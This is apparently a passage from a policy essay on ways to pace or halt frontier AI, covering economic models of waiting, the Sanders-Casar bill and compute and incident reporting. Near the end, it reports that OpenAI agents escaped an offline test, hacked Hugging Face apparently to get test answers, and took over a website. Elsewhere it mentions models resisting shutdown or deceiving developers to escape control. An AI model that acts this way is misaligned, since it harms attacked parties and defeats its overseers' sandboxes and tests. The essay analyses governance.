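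Many signatories meant something more limited than the immediate slowdown described in some coverage, including Gold's (2026) CNN article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, argued that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*).

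Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could refer to the recent hacking or to the end of humanity. The ambiguity helped to collect signatures, but engineers and diplomats can't work with it, because delaying American companies by six months requires a very different tool from stopping the whole world for decades.

### Pacing American companies first

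A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested some tools in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it calls tentative and the result of less than a week's work. The group would begin with the simplest option and move to a better one, either the second or the third, as the government learns.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Weakness the group admits |
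|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models | Some progress continues anyway |
| Compute shares | Spend at least 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on open safety research | Most of the delay comes early, when it is worth least |
| Older models only | Use only models trained at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk that outside assessors estimate below a limit | Assessors may be wrong, and companies will press them |

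The minimum share for outside customers requires a company to use a set percentage of its chips to run finished models that answer customers' requests. A company with 100,000 chips and a 70 per cent minimum must use 70,000 of them this way, so it keeps earning money but has at most 30,000 for everything else. The safety minimum takes another 25,000, which leaves 5,000 for making models more capable. If the customer share rises to 100 per cent, the company has no chips left for training and must leave idle any that its customers don't need. The group therefore says that a 100 per cent minimum essentially amounts to a pause.

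Companies could get round the rule by having an outside firm use the model to produce training data and sell it back, or by training on records of their customers' use. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and place auditors inside the companies to check that the chips are serving customers. Even under a complete pause, companies could stockpile training data in advance, and human engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

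The safety share raises a different problem because regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used these chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But companies may keep their best code out of their safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start the share at about 5 per cent and adjust the rules before raising it.

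A more basic difficulty is that a fixed share causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and stronger models could help with safety research. It therefore prefers the risk ceiling in principle, and gives the example of a ceiling of 1 per cent per company per month on the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but aviation regulators have decades of crash records to work from. It is hard to see how an assessor of AI companies would distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk.

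### One country's halt, and an improvised one

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make its companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. That weakens the argument for preparing early, at least for a domestic halt. The events of 2026 partly support the claim. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. But these improvised measures restricted access to finished models. A company can keep training in private while it withholds a release, and checking that it has stopped requires auditors with access that takes more than a day to negotiate.

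Improvising a halt between countries would be much more disruptive. The group expects that, without preparation, the United States and China might have to shut down most of their chips for a time to reassure each other. If engineers had already developed equipment that restricts chips to serving customers, the two countries might only need to install it.

The group estimates that China's models are four to eight months behind American ones. China learns a great deal from American models and methods, so the group estimates it would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. An American halt could therefore gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades. But if the agreement collapsed, progress could be very fast because unused compute would have piled up.

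Most of what Winter and Bullock recommend is useful to a single country, but the value of an off switch depends far more on what other governments do. In an invented example, an improvised American pause gains eight months and a prepared one gains twelve, so preparing at home adds four. An international halt would gain ten years, but only if governments had prepared for it, and prepared governments would agree to it in only one crisis out of twenty. Preparing for that halt therefore adds six months on average, more than preparing at home. If they would agree in only one crisis out of forty, it adds three months, and preparing at home is the better use of the money.

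### Political reach and concentrated power

Barnett and Scher think a warning could quickly create the political will for a halt, and that the means to carry one out must exist by then. But building much of what is needed also takes political will. A chip register that covers China and inspections of Chinese data centres would both need China's consent, so governments would have to negotiate them before deciding whether to halt. The AI Futures Project's first steps avoid this problem because they need no treaty. It would test a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent at American companies, agree in advance on which auditors get access to what, and fund equipment for checking other countries' compliance.

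One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the comparison with nuclear arms control fails because AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are closely related to goods that billions of people use. Buterin's scheme exempts consumer devices and covers only industrial hardware. That answers the objection only while dangerous systems need industrial amounts of compute, and by his own estimate that may not be very long.

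Barnett and Scher concede that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they rely on careful design and shared control to limit the risk. They rate the danger of locking in something like a global dictatorship as "mid" under their own scenario, the same as under today's light regulation. In its 2026 summary, MIRI calls the risk relatively low if countries build the switch together before any of them dominates. Both ratings come from people who want the switch. Mowshowitz is impatient with critics who see "international tyranny" in any groundwork for cooperation, but that does not address the narrower worry that a government might use the switch against particular companies or rivals.

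Buterin and the AI Futures Project address that worry by making the tool hard to use against a single company. Buterin's signatures keep all the chips running or none of them, and a compute share applies equally to every frontier company. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could more easily turn a risk ceiling against a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. But a tool that is hard to use selectively does more damage when it is used. A 90 per cent cut in compute would disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on AI as well as training runs, so governments might hesitate until it was too late, which lowers q. The minimum share for customers has an advantage here, because existing models stay in service even at 100 per cent.

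## The cases for waiting and for slowing AI now

Some opponents of AI legislation and some supporters of an immediate slowdown use the same economic argument, based on option value, that a society should hesitate before taking irreversible steps while knowledge is improving. The opponents are concerned about passing laws, because legislatures seldom repeal them, while the supporters are concerned about the spread of the technology. The two groups disagree about which is harder to reverse.

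### Not legislating as an option

Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of real options to law in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A real option is a firm's right, but not its obligation, to invest later. Rinehart thinks regulators hold a similar right, since they can write a rule now or keep the authority to write one later. In his view, a rule with good immediate effects may still be a mistake if it reduces their flexibility.

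Rinehart is responding to people who worry about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Winter and Bullock start from the same problem and want governments to prepare, but Rinehart thinks that in young markets a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. He takes his description of the gap from Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst known for defending "permissionless innovation". Under that principle, people may try new technologies by default, and governments deal with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and Rinehart gives an economic reason for doing so.

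In his account, waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law, discrimination cases and the power to recall products. He also distrusts corporate requests for new statutes. He thinks Meta supports federal rules on children's apps largely because one federal law is less risky for the company than many state laws and lawsuits. Hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty they were meant to remove.

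Even the prospect of a legal change can discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. This supports Rinehart's argument about costs, although the fall in patents doesn't show how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

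His argument is weaker on whether the option keeps its value while regulators wait. An option is worth keeping only if its holder can still use it later, and Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken as information improves. Closing borders does the most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and achieves little once the disease is everywhere. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems that spread quickly and connect to one another could follow the same pattern.

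Whether rules are permanent also depends on the kind of rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed binding reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute would have been much harder to remove. Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest against acts of Congress and weakest against executive orders, guidance and voluntary standards, which a new administration can drop.

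### Measures that restrict nothing

The case for waiting depends on how much of a law's benefit survives the delay. Suppose a strict licensing law would save 60 units if AI proved dangerous and waste 20 if it did not, and the chance of danger is 30 per cent. Passing the law now is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20, or 4. A legislature that waits to find out avoids the waste, but it acts late and gets only part of the saving. If two-thirds of the saving survives the delay, waiting is worth 12. If a fifth survives, waiting is worth 3.6, slightly less than passing the law now.

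If a reporting duty that costs 1 in total and limits nothing lets the late law keep half of the saving instead of a fifth, waiting is worth 9 − 1 = 8, twice as much as legislating now. People who favour waiting therefore have a reason to support low-cost preparation, because it makes waiting a better policy. Rinehart doesn't draw this conclusion, but he comes close when he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", since evaluation and incident reporting are forms of detection.

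Part of Rinehart's argument still applies. If the reporting duty costs 1 every year and Congress leaves it in place for ten years, it costs 10, and waiting with reports is worth −1. An expiry date solves most of this problem. A duty that lapses after three years costs 3, which leaves waiting with reports at 6, still the best choice. Rinehart's point about repeal is therefore a good reason to write expiry dates into preparatory laws rather than reject those laws, unless the agency that reads the reports uses them mainly to justify more rules, as would happen under Jack Clark's ratchet.

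### Steps a later government could not undo

People who want restraint now reply that the technology is what is permanent. The clearest example is the release of model weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models to comply with export controls. If the company has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. A later law could be used to punish some of those people, but not to retrieve the copies.

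Withholding a model's weights is much easier to reverse than publishing them, because the company can publish next year what it kept private this year. But researchers and small firms lose a year of access, and outsiders miss faults they would have found in the model. Published models also fall behind newer ones, so the danger from any one release is roughly limited to what that model can do, although users may learn to get more out of it. Keeping the option open is therefore a reason to delay publishing the strongest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, but little reason to withhold a model whose abilities are already common.

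AI can be hard to remove once it is in use, even when a company keeps the model's weights private. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on. A government would have to replace such a system before switching it off.

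If these steps are the irreversible ones, the true counterpart of cutting emissions is scaling AI up more slowly. In the test, q is close to 1 for slower scaling, as it is for a carbon tax. The difficulty is c, which includes everything people would have gained from the delayed systems.

### Gradual adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, weigh that cost against the danger. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, sectors that have switched try to go back, and some can't. While it hasn't come, society grows more confident that it never will. A planner who cares about total output should move a sector to the new technology when

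N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, assuming that the new one suits every sector equally well. The left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the current chance that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is the old technology's future output plus damage of h times the new technology's output. The old and new technologies' outputs grow at rates g_O and g_N, and the planner discounts the future at rate ρ.

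Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20 per cent chance of harm, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms. They also assume that any disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, that half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and that damage runs from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, even the least harmful sector should switch only if the new technology is more than 25 per cent more productive than the old. Each year without a disaster lowers both that chance and the required lead in productivity. When the first sector should switch, the required lead is between 11 and 12 per cent if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and about 17 per cent if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

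| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector should switch | after about 18 years | after about 9 years |
| All sectors should have switched | after about 40 years | after almost 60 years |
| Chance of harm above which the most dangerous sector should never switch | 14% | 2% |

Acemoglu and Lensman report the middle row, and the other two follow from the condition above. The planner starts adopting the better technology earlier but finishes later. Faster growth makes the damage grow faster and makes a delay of a few decades matter less to the total, so the planner is more cautious about the riskiest uses.

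Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since uses that harm the public, such as disinformation on a social media platform, can be very profitable. A uniform tax slows all sectors but cannot change their order. Sector-specific taxes could correct both the pace and the order if officials knew the damage in each sector. With less knowledge, officials could let low-damage sectors adopt freely and make high-damage ones wait until a set date. In this model, that always improves on doing nothing if the dividing line between sectors and the date are well chosen.

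The delays of forty and sixty years shouldn't guide policy directly, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask for caution. The longer delay depends on a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between the discount rate and the growth rate of the new technology, and the model breaks down if AI growth exceeds the discount rate. When damage is small compared with output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anybody uses it, but customers pay for much of the improvement. The result concerns use across the economy, so it doesn't directly support a halt in training.

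### Learning from use and learning with time

The most disputed assumption is that society learns about harm simply by waiting. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harm only if people use the technology. He thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials but less well for technologies whose effects depend on how large numbers of people respond, such as a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial.

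A simplified version of his model shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are two periods of equal weight and a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful. Full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage of 40, a net loss of 30. In the first case, society learns only from use, and half use reveals a real harm half of the time. In the second, society learns by the second period whether AI is harmful, however much it is used. The table gives the expected total over both periods for three starting levels of use, assuming society makes the best choice it can afterwards.

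| How society learns | Can it undo adoption? | No use at first | Half use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use | yes | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Only from use | no | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| With time | yes | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| With time | no | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In the second row, starting at half use yields an expected 1 in the first period. There is a 10 per cent chance that harm appears, and then society is stuck at half use and loses 15. Otherwise it moves to full use, which adds an expected 5 (8 from the cases where AI is safe minus 3 from the cases where the harm stayed hidden). The total is 1 − 1.5 + 5, or 4.5. The exact optimum in that row is to start at two-thirds use.

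If society can undo adoption, it should begin at full use, whether learning comes with time or only through use. If it cannot undo adoption and learning comes with time, it should wait. The hard case is when society cannot undo adoption and learns only through use. The best policy is then a partial start, because a complete pause would prevent nearly all the learning that was the reason to wait.

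If the chance of harm rises to 30 per cent, each period of full use loses 2 on average. A full trial is still worthwhile if society can undo adoption and learns only from use, because the trial gains 5 in total. Gans's general condition for such a trial is that the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)G/(H + δG), where G is the benefit, H the damage and δ the weight on the second period. (His 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff equation requires a plus.) The cutoff here is 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if nobody learned anything. If society cannot undo adoption, no amount of use is worthwhile at 30 per cent. Because waiting teaches nothing, a temporary pause would then become permanent.

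Anyone proposing a pause therefore has to say what people will learn during it and how. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a compromise. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, then uses the trial's results to release the algorithm or withdraw it. With frontier AI, people probably have to learn both from tests and from use. Testers can measure whether a model helps with a cyber attack before anyone else uses it, but they can't test what it will do to schools or jobs over ten years.

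Gans also recommends spending on ways to limit damage, such as cyber security, social insurance and archives that forgers cannot alter. He calls this spending a form of insurance. It reduces the harm from trial use, but it also makes the lessons less valuable, since there is less damage to avoid. He would fund a wider range of AI designs too, so that regulators have alternatives if the dominant one proves harmful. Military priorities shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and safer or more efficient designs were passed over. Funding research on several AI designs restricts nobody now, so it belongs with the preparatory measures, although advocates of preparation rarely mention it.

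### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

The models so far do not account for companies knowing more about their systems than officials do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) includes this gap. In its model, a developer learns privately as it scales up and gains more than society does from continuing. The developer cannot return to a lower level, since people who have learned to build something don't forget how. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across possible patterns of learning.

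They propose a fixed entry fee, no charge for each further step, and a hard limit at which the developer must stop. Below the limit, the developer responds freely to bad news, and if even a company that gains from continuing decides to stop, society would want it to stop too. The limit protects against what they call weak optimism, in which mildly good news keeps the company going although the regulator would stop if it knew the same things. Years without a disaster could produce weak optimism. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't stop a company in that state, and society's losses under such a tax can be unlimited.

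Two years later, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allowed for learning from both use and the passage of time. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled the pace and had only its own information. It makes that path a ceiling and revises it as it learns. For example, a regulator might let the largest permitted training run double each year while tests find no problems, and freeze it when they do. Companies may always go slower.

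Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof has two steps. First, if a company knew nothing that the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than steer the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than that. Second, a better-informed company under the ceiling never leaves society worse off than direct steering by the regulator would. The company departs from the ceiling only by going slower, and because it is more willing than society to take risks, its reasons for going slower are good reasons for society too.

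They also prove that, among policies with the same guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to rewrite later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give way can plan accordingly. The speed limit also gives laws and safety research time to reduce the harm, and the result still holds when they account for this effect.

This is the best theoretical support for slowing AI, but its conditions are demanding. The regulator must be able to enforce the ceiling and measure the level of the technology, which training compute does only imperfectly. The model has one company and no foreign rival. The ceiling also depends on what the regulator knows, so a regulator that learns nothing new has no basis for raising or lowering it. Koh and Sanguanmoo drew that lesson in 2024 when they stressed the value of regulatory expertise. Slowing AI therefore requires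 reports and testers as much as waiting does.

The two economists don't claim that the time for a limit has arrived. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies.

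### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

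The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input.

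The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within its first three weeks. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have included some existing models. The version that accompanied the bill covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The newer definition is narrower, but someone still has to decide when a system meets it, and a test for the ability to disempower humanity would be hard to design and dangerous to run.

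The option-value argument applies differently to the pause and the ban. It fits the pause fairly well, since the government would hold the technology where it is while it learns and builds an institution. However, the pause would end when the department is ready, regardless of what anyone has learned about the danger. If Congress underfunded the department, the pause would continue. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so each proposal puts the burden of government delay on the other side.

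The permanent ban rests on a judgement that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, so it doesn't need an argument about keeping options open. It would also be easier to reverse than the creation of superintelligence, because a later Congress could repeal it. Opponents can answer that a lost lead over China would also be hard to recover. The sponsors' answer is international agreement, which American law cannot guarantee.

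In March, Sanders had introduced a cruder bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). To support the September bill, his office cited the summer's hacking incidents and quoted promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said ten days earlier that AI legislation can't be rushed (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), and Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams thought he was using the word as a new name for AI in general.

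### Evidence that should change minds

Rinehart names no event that would persuade him to support a statute, but his reasons imply some. He trusts existing law, so a serious harm that agencies noticed but had no power to stop would count against his position. So would the quick repeal of a mistaken AI statute, because his case depends on such mistakes lasting. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the incident is an ambiguous test of his view. Sanders's office stresses that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what had happened. But hacking was already illegal, so Rinehart could reply that the problem was poor detection rather than a gap in the law.

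Years without a disaster should weaken the case for restraint, but how much depends on how soon harm would appear. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, in which case three years without one lower the chance of harm from 20 per cent to about 18. If the average were two years, the same three years would lower it to about 5 per cent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's verdict on the pause letter is therefore persuasive only to someone who expected trouble early. People who feared systems far more capable than those of 2023 have learned little from the absence of disasters with weaker ones.

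Evidence that adoption is reversible should move them more. If officials or companies withdrew AI, at modest cost, from several sectors that had come to depend on it, η would fall. If η were 10 per cent instead of 50 in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, then at their starting 20 per cent chance of harm, the new technology would need to be only 5 per cent better than the old in the least harmful sector, instead of 25 per cent. Both figures shrink as the chance of harm falls. Published weights would still be unrecoverable, so the case for caution about releasing them would remain.

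Sanders and Casar's summaries mention no finding that would lift the ban on superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Someone with that view would not accept testing superintelligence to gather evidence, because a failed test could cause the catastrophe.

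## Whether early reporting makes later rules cheaper

Waiting, preparing and slowing down all work better if officials know more next year than they do today. Two of the five preparatory measures, compute reporting and incident reporting, are meant mainly to inform them. Supporters expect both to cost little (a small c) and to make a later restriction faster and better targeted (a large S). We can check these expectations against a little experience, since the US government collected some compute reports in 2024 and California has required incident reports since January 2026.

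### What companies would have reported about compute

The most detailed American plan is a proposed rule from September 2024, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. Either of two activities would have brought a company under the rule:

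- training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, building or possessing a cluster of fast-networked machines that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second

BIS planned a separate survey for models that learn mainly from biological sequences, with a much lower line of 10²³ operations.

Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the training and its protection against sophisticated attackers, the ownership and security of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. BIS could demand corrections within 14 days and clarifications within seven. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more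 quarters.

The six-month forecast matters because training can be quick. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed. A company that planned and finished a run between two quarterly notices would report it only afterwards. Even if the company gave notice just before starting, BIS might not receive the detailed answers until after the run had ended. The scheme would therefore have kept officials well informed about the industry as a whole, but it would have been an unreliable way to warn them about a single run.

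### One survey in fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect this information. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. It published the proposed rule in September and took comments until 11 October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government later abandoned the rule.

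The survey is the only data collection recorded in the Federal Register notice. Winter and Bullock write that the government gathered reports under the proposed rule, but a proposed rule isn't binding, and BIS says its data came from the survey. The notice doesn't give the number of companies that answered. The answers are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check whether they improved any decision.

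The developers who would have had to report didn't object to the basic idea. According to Winter and Bullock, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must keep them secure. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. A file on who holds the most valuable model weights and how they guard them would be very useful to a thief, so m, the expected harm from misuse, is not negligible even for a short form.

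Some conservatives objected to BIS's use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore had to justify its questions by military need. It argued that the armed forces would depend on these models and needed to know whether they were reliable and secure, and that officials needed to know whether to "stimulate development" of more of them. That is an odd basis for a reporting duty that others value as preparation for restricting AI.

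### What the reports cost and what they might save

BIS estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined and thought that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as an email every few months from about five companies. That is true of the quarterly notice but leaves out the questions that follow it. If five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000 hours a year, about half of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year.

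That is still tiny, and the test from the climate comparison shows roughly how little the reports would have to save. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a restriction proves justified and an even chance that officials would then use the reports, a year of reporting pays for itself when the saving would exceed $20 million. A badly aimed order could easily waste more than that. If it idled $10 billion of equipment with a five-year life for one month, the loss would be about $167 million, and avoiding it would justify eight years of reports. Adding ten government analysts at $250,000 each would raise the yearly cost to $3.5 million and the required saving to $70 million, so avoiding one such mistake would still justify two years of reporting.

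These figures assume that the reports would prevent the mistake, which the survey's history gives some reason to doubt. BIS needed only 88 days to question the industry for the first time. A handful of companies train the largest models, and officials already know which ones. A government starting from nothing could probably find out within three months who was training what, so the early reports would save about three months.

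Three months is a long time if a training run takes five weeks, but the stronger reason to begin reporting early is that some useful information can't be collected later. Officials with three years of reports can see how fast training runs are growing, how often companies' forecasts are wrong and which answers are evasive. A first survey taken in an emergency would cover only one point in time, and the companies answering it would know a restriction was coming. The reports would also cover clusters owned by companies that don't develop AI themselves, which officials are less likely to know about. The saving is therefore modest for the first order a government gives and larger for any rule that has to last.

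### Why fixed thresholds age

The compute rule depended on a numerical threshold, and such thresholds go out of date. Buterin's example of a bill with a $100 million threshold was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. DeepSeek's $6 million apparently covered only the final training run for the model underneath R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases, so the full cost of developing R1 was higher. A law with a cost threshold would still have had to specify which of these expenses to count.

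Winter and Bullock point out that changing the $100 million figure would have taken a new bill and many months, if the legislature could agree at all. Earlier drafts had let officials update the definition. The drafters probably added the fixed figure to assure startups that the law would never apply to them. Both choices were reasonable, but they conflict, because officials who can lower the figure to cover the next DeepSeek can also lower it to cover a startup.

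A threshold based on training operations becomes outdated in two ways. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, well below the threshold. As budgets grow, more companies will also cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. When BIS wrote its rule, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and BIS expected the number of companies covered to grow. The executive order directed the department to revise the thresholds as technology advanced, which would have helped with both problems while the order lasted.

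Three months before R1 appeared, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of compute thresholds. The objection is more serious for a ban than for a reporting requirement, because a misplaced licensing threshold stops a harmless project or lets a dangerous one through, while a misplaced reporting threshold produces an unnecessary form or a gap in the records. Reporting is therefore a fairly low-risk way to learn where a threshold should be before anything important depends on it.

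California's current law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and gives extra duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The revenue threshold protects startups, and revenue is hard to misreport. But the 10²⁶ threshold is written into the statute, so it will become outdated, as SB 1047's would have. The EU leaves much of the definition to a regulator, the European AI Office, but the AI Act itself bases its rules on the model rather than the company. Winter and Bullock note that this often leaves it unclear whether a modified model is a new one with its own obligations.

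### Three duties to report incidents

Governments need companies' help to learn about AI failures, because companies see them first and have reasons to keep quiet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a response to the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices but must publish them and report serious failures, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

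The table compares the three main duties. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is the standard way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | "Critical safety incidents", nearly all involving death or injury | The same definition | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
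| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state, through a new office in its financial regulator | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Position in July 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duty in force, enforcement still to come |

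A report under SB 53 is short. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it contains the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Companies above the revenue threshold must also send summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

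Such a form costs almost nothing, yet the industry opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that it made developers spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Late amendments partly addressed such complaints. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

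The second amendment mattered more than the penalty. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three now require actual harm, such as an injury following the theft of a model's weights, or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Newspapers would report most events in these three categories anyway. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

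### The summer of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of how well they could attack computer systems. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way online and broke in, apparently to get the test answers. The chronology below draws on a California Assembly background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026); reporting by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site; and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

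| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents. In a separate incident, its agents take over a German website |
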